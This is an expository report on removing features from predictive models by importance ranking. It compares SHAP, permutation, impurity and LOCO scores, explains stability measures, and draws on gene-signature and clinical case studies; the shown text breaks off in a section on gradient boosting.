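# Removing features from a model by importance ranking: how stable the rankings are and what pruning risks

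## What does it mean to remove features by importance ranking?

Removing features by importance ranking is a way to make a predictive model smaller. A practitioner trains a model, scores each input to estimate how much it matters, deletes the lowest-ranked inputs and retrains the model on the rest. The practice has spread through medicine, credit scoring and materials science, partly because standard software produces the scores in a line or two of code. Whether the deletion is wise depends on what the score measures, and the commonly used scores measure different things.

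### Features, training and held-out data

The models in this report mostly work on tables. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a house. One column holds the outcome the model must predict, and every other column is a *feature*, an input variable such as age or floor area. Training adjusts the model until its predictions for known cases are close to the recorded outcomes. A *loss* function measures the remaining error, for instance as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

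A flexible model can memorise its training rows, so practitioners measure its error on rows they set aside, called *held-out data*. If they also use those rows to pick features, the chosen features will suit those particular rows, and the held-out data will no longer be a reliable test. *Using Machine Learning to Investigate Predictors of Fasting Blood Glucose* (2026) takes the usual precaution of choosing which features to keep from a ranking based only on the development data, and it uses SHAP values from the test set only for interpretation.

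A *global importance ranking* orders all features by one score each, computed over a whole dataset. Four scores account for most such rankings.

### The mean absolute SHAP value

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players. Alone they earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 when joining first or second but only 2 when joining last, because the other two already earn 23. Averaged over the six orders, the shares are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3, which add up to 25.

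Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to the output of a model and named the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The players are now the features, and the winnings are the model's prediction for one case *x*. With *D* the set of all *d* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

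Here *S* runs over all sets of features that leave out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For each case, the SHAP values of all features sum to that case's prediction minus the average prediction.

So far this explains single predictions. To get a global score, practitioners drop the signs, so that pushes up and pushes down do not cancel, and average over *n* cases:

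$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|.$$

Neither formula uses the true outcome. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *xplainfi*, a paper on an R package for feature importance, where they place mean absolute SHAP on the scale of the predictions, not the loss. A feature that moves the predictions a lot therefore gets a high score even if it moves them away from the true outcome.

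### Two ways of leaving a feature out

The formula needs *v(S)*, the prediction with some features unknown, but most trained models demand a value in every column. Something has to fill the gap, and there are two standard choices. *Interventional* SHAP draws the missing values from their marginal distribution, meaning from the dataset at large, whatever the known features happen to be. *Observational* SHAP draws them from the conditional distribution, meaning from cases that agree with the known values:

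$$v^{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v^{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where *f* is the model and the bar marks the features outside *S*.

If the number of rooms is missing for a house of 40 square metres, the interventional method fills it in with the room count of any house in the data, which is occasionally nine. The model must then make a prediction for a nine-room house of 40 square metres. The training data contained no such house, so training did not constrain this prediction, but it still counts towards the score. The observational method would draw from houses of about 40 square metres and get one or two rooms.

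Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independent features to make it computable, which turns it into the marginal, or interventional, version. Conditional distributions are hard to sample from, and the interventional version is now more common in practice, according to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. SHAP's uniqueness theorem does not settle the choice between the two, because it applies only once somebody has fixed *v*, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

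The choice between interventional and observational SHAP can change which features get any credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. For a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so body mass index, with a coefficient of zero, scored zero. Observational SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

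Chen and colleagues argue that interventional and observational SHAP values suit different tasks. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, interventional values identified more effective changes. Observational values found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that drove a simulated drug response. Pruning doesn't clearly match either task, because interventional SHAP faithfully describes the current model, but the practitioner is about to replace that model.

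### Permutation importance, impurity importance and LOCO

*Permutation importance* goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced it with random forests in 2001. One shuffles a single column of the data, leaves the model as it is and records how much the loss *L* rises:

$$\text{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr].$$

*Y* is the outcome, the tilde marks the shuffled column, and the subscript −*j* marks all the other columns. Unlike SHAP, this score uses the outcome, but shuffling creates the same impossible rows as interventional SHAP. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) notes that in a model with columns for sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data contain pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions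 retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

*Impurity importance*, often called gain importance in software for boosted trees, exists only for models built from decision trees. A tree sorts cases by a chain of questions, each about one feature, and each question splits a group into two purer ones. Suppose a group holds 50 patients who fell ill and 50 who did not. Its Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared class shares, is 0.5. If a split on age produces two groups of 50 with shares of 80 and 20 per cent, each has an impurity of 0.32, and the split has earned age 0.18. Variance and entropy can take the place of the Gini index, as *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) explains. The full score adds up these decreases over every split on the feature, weights each by the share of cases that reach it, and averages over the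 trees:

$$\text{Imp}_j=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{T}\;\sum_{t\in T:\,t\text{ splits on }j}p(t)\,\Delta(t).$$

*N_T* is the number of trees, *p(t)* is the share of cases at node *t*, and Δ(*t*) is the decrease at that node. Training produces the score without any further predictions, which is a large part of its appeal.

The last of the four, leave-one-covariate-out (*LOCO*), actually deletes a feature. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed training the model a second time without feature *j* and comparing the two models' errors on new data.

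$$\text{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr].$$

The retrained model can make up for the removed column by using the others differently, and it predicts only on real rows. This requires one extra round of training per feature, and more if training is random and needs repeating.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat SHAP, permutation importance and LOCO as different ways to simulate removing a feature. SHAP and permutation importance replace the feature's values with other values, while LOCO trains a separate model without the feature. SHAP measures the change in predictions, while permutation importance and LOCO measure the change in loss.

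In a small simulation by Burk and colleagues, permutation importance and LOCO score the same features differently. The outcome is twice a feature x1 plus a feature x3, with a little noise. A feature x2 has no effect of its own but correlates with x1 at 0.8, and x4 is pure noise. With random forests, permutation importance gave x1 a score 3.7 times that of x3. Under LOCO, which refits the model without the feature being scored, the ratio was only 1.5, because x2 partly stands in for x1 when x1 is removed. Permutation importance also put x2 well above x4, while LOCO put it slightly below, though both LOCO scores were tiny and came from a single refit.

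### Three pruning procedures

In an invented example simple enough to work by hand, a linear model predicts a household's heating bill from five features, all normally distributed and rescaled to a variance of 1. Floor area and number of rooms correlate at 0.9, and the other three features are independent. With unlimited data, mean absolute SHAP is the absolute value of the coefficient times 0.80, the average distance of a standard normal variable from its mean. Permutation importance under squared loss is twice the squared coefficient, a result that Hooker and Mentch prove for least-squares models. LOCO is the squared coefficient times the share of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict, which is 0.19 for floor area and for rooms and 1 for the rest. Impurity importance cannot be computed here, because a linear model has no splits.

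| Feature | Coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | −1.0 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Insulation | −0.8 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Boiler age | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Floor area | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Number of rooms | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

**Keeping the top k** means choosing the number of features in advance and deleting the rest at once. With k = 3, ranking by the SHAP column keeps temperature, insulation and boiler age. After retraining, the squared error is 0.77 higher than with all five features, which together had reduced it by 2.77. Deleting only insulation, the second-ranked feature, would have raised the error less.

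*Decoratypes* (2025), a project on machine learning for materials discovery, used this procedure with k = 20. It ranked features by SHAP values from a decision tree and a random forest, then used the top 20 as inputs to four kinds of model, including two that had played no part in the ranking. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also ended with 20 features. It started with the 25 that had the highest SHAP scores, then dropped the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair unless that feature was in the top ten. The paper's stated reason is that SHAP can divide credit among correlated features in ways that make the top of the list hard to trust fully.

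**Cut at a threshold.** The practitioner chooses a score and removes every feature below it, so the threshold determines how many features remain. The SHAP column could be cut at 0.35 or at the average score, 0.53, though both thresholds are arbitrary. The first removes only the number of rooms, and the error rises by 0.03. The second removes boiler age and floor area as well, and the error rises by 1.13.

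Zero is the least arbitrary cutoff for removing features by importance. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on the UK Biobank health database, started with 7,977 candidate features and removed those whose SHAP importance was zero in all five folds of the development data, before a slower statistical selection. The blood-glucose study applied the zero cutoff to permutation importance instead, removing features with negative values, which means that shuffling those features made the predictions slightly better.

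In **recursive feature elimination**, the practitioner deletes only the lowest-ranked feature, retrains the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats. In the heating example, the number of rooms goes first. In the retrained model, floor area also accounts for the effect of the number of rooms, so its coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.86 and its SHAP score from 0.40 to 0.69, which moves it from fourth place to second. Boiler age now ranks last and goes next. This leaves temperature, floor area and insulation, and the error has risen by 0.39, about half the increase from cutting to the top three in one step.

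*TuneAhead* (2026), a system that predicts how well fine-tuning a model will turn out, adds an error limit to the process. Each round drops the weakest feature and retrains, and the removal stands only if the cross-validated error stays within a fixed tolerance. After a preliminary filter and these rounds, 24 of the 57 candidate features remained. With a tolerance of 0.05 per step, this procedure would remove only the number of rooms from the heating model.

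### Why people prune, and how often

The most concrete reason to remove features is often to avoid measuring them. Each feature may require a blood test or a survey question for every future case, and a doctor may want to know whether a given biomarker is worth measuring. Fewer columns also make training and prediction faster. The SHAP screen for the dementia score was partly meant to reduce computation in the slower stage that followed. Removing features can also protect privacy, because data that was never collected can't leak. In the credit-scoring paper, the goal was a model that people could read. Removing features may also improve accuracy, because each useless column gives a flexible model another chance to fit noise.

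Whether overlap between features helps or hurts depends on the reason for removing one. If floor area carries nearly the same information as the number of rooms, deleting the number of rooms can speed up the model with little loss of information. The same overlap is a concern when the goal is privacy, because floor area still reveals much of what was deleted.

Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP is common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific papers from 2022 to 2024 that use it. Bernard and colleagues (2023) picked the top 20 of 48 routine medical measurements for predicting physiological age. Wang and colleagues (2022) picked the top 4 of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants to examine more closely. Rane and colleagues (2022), who predicted alcohol misuse from brain images, counted a feature as most significant if its score was at least twice the average, a rule that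 would keep no features in the heating example. But the list is better evidence that scientists rank features than that they delete them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that many such papers mention feature selection as a possibility, and that scientists are cautious about carrying it out. They mostly use the ranking to decide which features to interpret. Work like the dementia score and the materials project is better evidence of outright deletion, because the low-ranked columns were actually removed.

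### Three questions that pruning runs together

A person who deletes a low-ranked feature may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does this trained model use the feature?
- Does the feature carry information about the outcome?
- Would a retrained model predict as well without it?

Whether a model uses a feature, whether the feature carries information about the outcome, and whether the model needs it are easily confused questions that can have different answers. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show this with a simulation in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. Two of its five features were near-copies of each other and had nothing to do with the outcome, yet a linear model trained on the data included 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other. These terms nearly cancel on real rows. Shuffling either column stops them from cancelling, so permutation importance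 rated both features as relevant even though they carried no information about the outcome. A third feature did carry information, but only because it was a near-copy of a fourth on which the outcome depended directly, so a model that has the fourth can do without the third.

"Information about the outcome" is also ambiguous, because a feature can be informative on its own or informative given the others. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so a screen that tests features one by one would discard both. They stress that no single importance score can reveal both kinds of information.

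Burk and colleagues similarly distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm that trains new models on new samples, and to the process that generated the data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) separates how much one model relies on a feature from how much the algorithm does. Dropping the feature and refitting measures the algorithm's reliance. The paper also considers the range of reliance across all models that predict nearly as well.

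The model is retrained after pruning, so the decision to remove features should depend on how the retrained model performs. Interventional SHAP, permutation importance and impurity importance all describe the model before any features are removed. Of the four methods, only LOCO measures the effect of removing a feature and retraining, and it does so for one feature at a time. In the heating example, LOCO gives floor area a score of 0.05 and the number of rooms a score of 0.03, so both appear to matter little. Removing them together reduces performance by 0.77, about ten times the sum of their separate scores.

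## How is ranking stability measured, and how much do rankings change with the data sample?

The scores in the heating example assumed unlimited data. A real ranking comes from a finite sample, and another sample of the same size would give slightly different scores, so features with close scores can change places. To see how often this happens, researchers vary the data, rank the features again and compare the rankings. Some draw a *subsample*, a share of the rows without repeats. Others use the *bootstrap*, which draws rows with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. Cross-validation also produces subsamples. In the five-fold version, each training set leaves out a different fifth of the rows.

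### Comparing two rankings

*Spearman's correlation* compares positions. If feature *i* has rank *rᵢ* in one list and *r′ᵢ* in the other, and there are *d* features and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{d}(r_i-r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

*Kendall's correlation* compares pairs. It counts the pairs of features that both lists put in the same order, *C*, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, *D*:

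$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Both correlations are 1 for identical lists, −1 for reversed lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. The *top-k Jaccard overlap* ignores order. It takes the sets *A* and *B* of the *k* highest-ranked features in each list and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

A change in ranking affects pruning only if it moves a feature across the cut-off. The SHAP order in the heating example was outdoor temperature, insulation, boiler age, floor area and number of rooms, and the practitioner kept the top three. If a new sample swaps temperature and insulation, Spearman's correlation with the old list is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8, but the practitioner still deletes the same two features. If the new sample instead swaps boiler age and floor area, both correlations are the same as before, but the practitioner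 now deletes boiler age and keeps floor area, and the Jaccard overlap between the old and new sets of kept features falls from 1 to 0.5.

In a table with many features, the correlations can mislead in the other direction, making a stable selection look unstable. If the same 20 of 1,000 features always rank highest, in the same order, and the other 980 are useless and rank randomly, Spearman's correlation is only about 0.06. Yet a practitioner who keeps the top 20 would select the same features every time.

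### The selection stability score

The Jaccard overlap has a weakness of its own, which is that it rewards keeping many features. Someone who keeps five of six features by rolling a die will get an average overlap of 0.72 between two rolls. Nogueira and colleagues compared 15 stability measures and proposed one that corrects for such chance agreement. Hamer and Dupont (2021), in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, give it as

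$$\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f).$$

*M* is the number of runs, $\hat p_f$ is the share of runs that selected feature *f*, and $\bar k$ is the average number of features selected. A feature adds the most to the numerator when half the runs select it, and nothing when all or none do. The denominator is the numerator's average value if each run picked its features at random, so random selection scores about 0 and identical sets score 1.

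If a practitioner keeps three of six features in each of four runs, two features might be kept every time, two kept twice each, and two never kept. Only the two features kept twice have any variance, which is 4/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/3 for each. The numerator is the average variance across all six features, (2/3)/6, or about 0.11. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, where 0.5 is the share of features kept in each run. The score is 1 − 0.11/0.25, or about 0.56.

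Counting overlaps also gives 0.56. Two runs share 2.33 features on average, while random picks of three from six would share 1.5. The difference of 0.83 is 0.56 of the 1.5-feature gap between chance and perfect agreement. The average Jaccard overlap for these four runs is 0.67, lower than the 0.72 for the die.

The score is also the same for the features kept as for the features deleted, which makes it suitable for pruning. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, treat values below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.75 as intermediate to good, and higher values as excellent. These bands are conventions, and a score depends heavily on how strongly the researchers perturbed the data.

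The score is less informative for a practitioner because it counts every swap in full, even one between nearly redundant features. If half the runs keep floor area and the other half keep the number of rooms, the score falls even though the retrained models would predict almost equally well. Hamer and Dupont list such redundancy among the causes of unstable selection, along with noisy data, a rare outcome class and too few samples per feature. They consider redundancy and the shortage of samples the likely main causes in biomedicine. SelectArena, a benchmark of feature selection, also found that stability rises with the number of samples per feature.

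The score also doesn't measure whether the selected features are the right ones. Hamer and Dupont point out that an algorithm that always returns the same arbitrary set is perfectly stable. Wallsberger and colleagues found a milder case in simulated data, where they knew which features mattered. They trained XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, on 100 bootstrap samples of a table with 20,000 rows and ten features, and kept the top six features each time. Ranking by mean absolute SHAP gave a stability score of 0.73, close to their "excellent" band, but the selected features were almost never the correct six.

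A repeat of the test used a table where the rarer outcome was twice as common. Two related methods, SAGE and Shapley effects, now found the correct set most of the time, with stability above 0.8. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the loss instead of the prediction, while Shapley effects divide up the variance of the model's output. Mean absolute SHAP still rarely found the correct set, and its stability was 0.69. The models separated the two outcomes almost perfectly in every case, so neither a good stability score nor good accuracy would have revealed that a set was wrong. The data were synthetic and came from a single generating process, so the size of the gap between methods may differ on other tables.

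### The cancer gene signatures

Unstable rankings first became widely known as a problem in cancer research. In the early 2000s, several groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours and published short lists of genes, called gene signatures, to predict which patients would do badly. The lists hardly overlapped. For example, one list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common. The groups had studied different patients and used different microarrays and statistical methods, any of which could have explained the small overlap.

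Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) ruled out those explanations in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* by using a single dataset and a single method. The dataset covered 5,852 genes in 96 patients. They drew ten different groups of 77 patients and, within each group, ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with staying free of metastases for five years. They then listed the top 70 genes for each group, the same number that the original study of these data had kept.

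On average, two lists shared 33.7 of their 70 genes, even though any two groups had at least 58 patients in common. Drawing the 77 patients with replacement, to imitate independent groups, reduced the average overlap to 12.2. By the formula above, these overlaps correspond to stability scores of about 0.48 and 0.16. The ranking method and the pool of patients were the same, so the difference comes from the resampling scheme. Neither score is clearly the true one, because groups drawn without replacement share so many patients that they overstate stability, while a group drawn with replacement has only about 53 different patients, which may understate it.

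The rankings changed because many genes had similar correlations with outcome. At a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, 1,234 genes correlated with outcome, and the strongest correlations were between about 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, sampling error shifted each correlation by about 0.1, which was enough to give a gene ranked near 1,000 a real chance of entering the top 70 in another sample.

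Prediction accuracy was affected much less than the gene lists were. Ein-Dor and colleagues built classifiers from successive sets of 70 lower-ranked genes (71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on) and found seven that predicted as well as the top 70, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. The test set had only 19 patients, too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy, so they repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data. In more than 70 per cent of these, at least one lower-ranked set matched the top 70. They concluded that the top 70 might predict well but should not be the main candidates for drug targets, because many genes with a known role in cancer were not among them.

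Michiels, Koscielny and Hill made a related proposal in *The Lancet* the same year. They called for a "multiple random validation strategy", in which researchers split their patients into training and validation sets many times instead of once.

In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany introduced a method for calculating how many samples are needed for any desired overlap between two gene lists. They estimated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. Nobody had a dataset that large, and a few years later Kim had to merge eight datasets to assemble 1,372 samples for *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*.

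*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011) compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Eleven signatures had a weaker link to survival than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger link than 95 per cent of the random sets. When the signal is spread over so many features, almost any selection will predict reasonably well, so a gene's selection is weak evidence of its individual importance.

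Gene data are an extreme case, with 60 times as many features as patients even after filtering. Rankings are much less prone to this kind of instability in a table with 30 columns and 10,000 rows. But they can still change with the sample when several features' scores differ by less than the sampling error, which is common near the cut-off.

### Impurity and permutation rankings on 26 datasets

*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) compares 15 feature selection methods on 26 public tabular classification datasets, using at most 1,500 rows from each. The methods kept between 5 and 20 features, and Oh then trained four kinds of model on them. Oh measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The stability score compared the features selected in the five training sets of a cross-validation.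 Oh then repeated the study with most of the methods on 24 more datasets.

| Method | Stability, 26 datasets | AUC, 26 datasets | Stability, 24 datasets | AUC, 24 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest impurity | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| Univariate F-test | 0.844 | 0.853 | 0.735 | 0.759 |
| Recursive elimination with a forest | 0.782 | 0.860 | 0.659 | 0.796 |
| VSURF | 0.722 | 0.866 | not run | not run |
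| Random-forest permutation | 0.518 | 0.862 | 0.386 | 0.788 |
| TOP-Gain | 0.514 | 0.869 | 0.444 | 0.807 |
| ReliefF | 0.455 | 0.802 | 0.360 | 0.735 |

Of the two rankings that come from a random forest, impurity importance scored 0.853 for stability and permutation importance 0.518, while their AUCs on the first group of datasets differed by 0.0001. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either ranking, but impurity importance gives a much more repeatable answer about which features survive.

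A score that favours certain features for reasons unrelated to the outcome will favour them in every sample, which makes its ranking more stable. The higher stability of impurity importance therefore doesn't show that its ranking is better. Oh notes that both forest scores are biased when features are correlated or have different scales. Any two of the five training sets also share three quarters of their rows, so all the stability figures in the table are higher than a bootstrap would give and aren't comparable with the gene-list figures.

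Oh describes the results as the familiar trade-off between stability and accuracy, and Oh's method, TOP-Gain, is the most accurate and among the least stable. But some methods don't fit this trade-off. ReliefF, which scores features by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours, had the lowest AUC and the lowest stability score. VSURF, an older method that builds up a feature set with random forests, was nearly as accurate as TOP-Gain and much more stable, but it needed 21 times as much computation on a single processor core.

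Some of the instability was noise that more computing could remove. In TOP-Gain, which adds features one at a time and fits a small forest for each candidate, using 160 trees per forest instead of 40 raised stability by 0.105 and changed the AUC by only 0.001. The scoring method also reduces noise. For each row, TOP-Gain checks how much the candidate raises the predicted probability of the correct class, using only trees that did not train on that row, then averages the increases and ignores the decreases. Most candidates have no real effect on most rows, so their changes are random noise around zero, and counting only the increases cuts the variance of that noise by about two thirds. When Oh replaced this criterion with plain accuracy in the same procedure, stability fell from 0.51 to 0.27.

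Oh also separated the effect of the data from the effect of chance in training. On six datasets, Oh scored the same candidates 20 times with different random seeds and 20 times with different subsamples of 80 per cent of the rows. With forests of 40 shallow trees, the average Spearman correlation between TOP-Gain's rankings was 0.62 when only the seed changed and 0.61 when the data changed, so the seed affected the ranking about as much as the choice of rows. A resampling study that retrains the model with a fresh seed each time therefore mixes the two effects. Isolating the effect of the sample requires holding the seed fixed or averaging over many seeds.

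### Two clinical studies

*Predictors of guideline-concordant treatment intensification in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* (Odro, Bychinski and colleagues, 2026) examines which patient characteristics predicted whether patients received the combination treatment that guidelines recommend. Of the 42 patients, 32 had received it and 10 had not. The researchers repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave 100 overlapping training sets, and ran recursive feature elimination with a random forest in each.

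Feature elimination kept insurance coverage for the newer hormone drugs in all 100 runs, the proportion of biopsy samples containing cancer in 71, state of residence in 46 and smoking history in 45. Odro and colleagues then ran the elimination once more on all 42 patients. This run kept insurance coverage, the biopsy measure and smoking history, but dropped state of residence, even though state of residence had been kept in one more of the 100 runs than smoking history.

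The resampling gives no reason to treat the two features differently. Even with 100 independent samples, a share of 45 per cent would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and these samples overlapped. A single run on the full data determined which feature was kept, but that run is only one more result from a procedure that kept smoking history less than half the time. A rule based on selection frequency, such as stability selection, would keep both features or drop both at nearly any threshold.

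The raw counts provide little evidence about smoking. Of the 32 patients who received the recommended treatment, 16 had smoked, as had 4 of the 10 who did not receive it. If one more of those 10 had smoked, the proportions would have been equal. The groups differed more in insurance coverage, which 6 of the 10 lacked, compared with 1 of the 32. Smoking could still matter in combination with other features, but 10 patients are too few to show it.

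The final model's SHAP ranking does not show this instability. Smoking history came second, ahead of the biopsy measure that had survived 71 runs. Odro and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and ask for larger samples, but they also write that all three features "were consistently identified as influential predictors", which is hard to reconcile with the 45 per cent figure. The model's accuracy does not help settle the question, because the abstract gives the random forest an AUC of 0.650, the results table gives 0.722, and both have confidence intervals more than 0.4 wide.

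Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026) reported a much more reassuring result in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*. They used data from 206 children with a bacterial lung infection, 42 of whom needed oxygen. Their best model was a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two groups. To check its SHAP ranking, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the 165 training cases and recomputed the ranking on each. The five leading features, including two blood markers of inflammation and tissue damage, each stayed in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples. The researchers concluded that the ranking was robust and did not depend on a particular data split.

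That conclusion depends on whether the support vector machine was retrained on each bootstrap sample. The paper describes computing SHAP values for the model on each sample but does not mention retraining it. If the same fitted model was used throughout, the bootstrap changed only which children the SHAP values were averaged over, and the test did not measure how much the model depends on its training data.

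In the heating example, suppose there are 165 households and the random variation in their bills has a variance of 1. If the model stays fixed and only the households change, boiler age and floor area swap places in one or two of every hundred samples. If the practitioner also refits the model on each sample, they swap in about 30. Floor area is so closely tied to the number of rooms that its coefficient varies widely between fits, which a test with a fixed model can't detect. Coppola and colleagues' top five could have the same problem, because it includes both the percentage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and the ratio of neutrophils to another type.

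The figure of 98 to 100 per cent also shows only that five features stayed in the top five, possibly in a different order. It does not measure the stability of the lowest-ranked features, which are the ones a practitioner would delete when pruning. Coppola and colleagues used the ranking to interpret their model, and for that purpose the top of the list is what matters.

### Noise from the explainer itself

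SHAP values can change even when the data and the model stay the same. For each feature, the Shapley formula averages over every set of other features that could already be known, called a *coalition*, and a model with 20 features has more than 500,000 coalitions per feature. Most general-purpose explainers sample some of these coalitions and fill in the unknown features from a limited number of *background* rows, 100 in the pneumonia study. A different draw of coalitions or background rows gives different values. For tree-based models, faster algorithms can avoid sampling coalitions, but the interventional version still depends on the background rows.

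Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether such a ranking is settled. In the simplest case, each score is an average of *n* random draws, and the question is whether the gap between two neighbouring features is large compared with its sampling error. The order of features *i* and *j* counts as verified if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\tilde\sigma_i^2/n_i+\tilde\sigma_j^2/n_j}}>z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

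where $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the variance of the individual draws, α is the error rate the user will accept, and *z* is the matching point of the normal distribution, 1.96 for α = 0.05. The full procedure has to allow for the fact that the user picked the winner after seeing the scores, and this simple form holds when the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out. Solving for the number of draws gives

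$$n'=\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}^2\,(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2)}{(\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j)^2}.$$

Halving the gap between two scores quadruples the draws needed to tell them apart. Features near the bottom of a ranking often have very similar scores, so establishing their order takes many draws.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer one procedure that verifies the order of the leading features from the top down, and another that verifies only which features belong to the top *K*. Pruning depends on the set, which is also easier to verify. One of their algorithms keeps sampling until the test passes. When sampling was limited, it failed to verify the order of the top five in nearly every setting they tried, but it could verify the set. Someone who tests after every batch of samples and stops at the first success will succeed by luck too often. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this either by using a test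 that remains valid however often it is run, or by discarding the samples for two features whose comparison failed and drawing new ones.

They tried the tests on neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each dataset 50 times. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, they could not verify even the top feature at the 5 per cent level for more than a quarter of the applicants. These were explanations of single predictions. A global ranking should be steadier, because averaging over many cases removes much of the sampling noise.

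Averaging over more cases doesn't remove all of the explainer's error. Mean absolute SHAP ignores signs, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a feature's true SHAP value is zero in every case and the explainer's error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the feature's score settles at about 0.8σ however many cases are averaged. The order of the lowest-ranked features can then reflect how noisy their estimates are, and a cut-off at exactly zero may remove nothing. Goldwasser and Hooker's tests assume unbiased scores, so they don't protect against this. Sampling more coalitions and background rows for each case reduces this bias.

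A statistically verified ranking applies only to the trained model it was computed from. In the heating example, the sample-size formula shows that about 134 households are enough to verify, at the 5 per cent level, that boiler age ranks above floor area. Even with 165 households, refitting the model would reverse that order about three times in ten.

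## How much do rankings change when the same model is trained again?

Retraining a model on the same rows can change its feature ranking, because many training algorithms use random numbers. A random forest draws a separate bootstrap sample for each tree, boosting software can train each tree on a random share of the rows and columns, and a neural network starts from random weights. The *seed* is the number that determines these random choices. In Oh's tests with small forests, a new seed reordered the features about as much as a new sample of rows did. Models that differ only in their seeds usually predict about equally well, so their accuracy is no reason to trust one ranking over another.

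### The first split in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another. The first tree fits the outcome *y*, and each later tree fits the *residuals*, the part of the outcome that the earlier trees have not yet explained:

$$r_t=y-\sum_{s<t}h_s(x),$$

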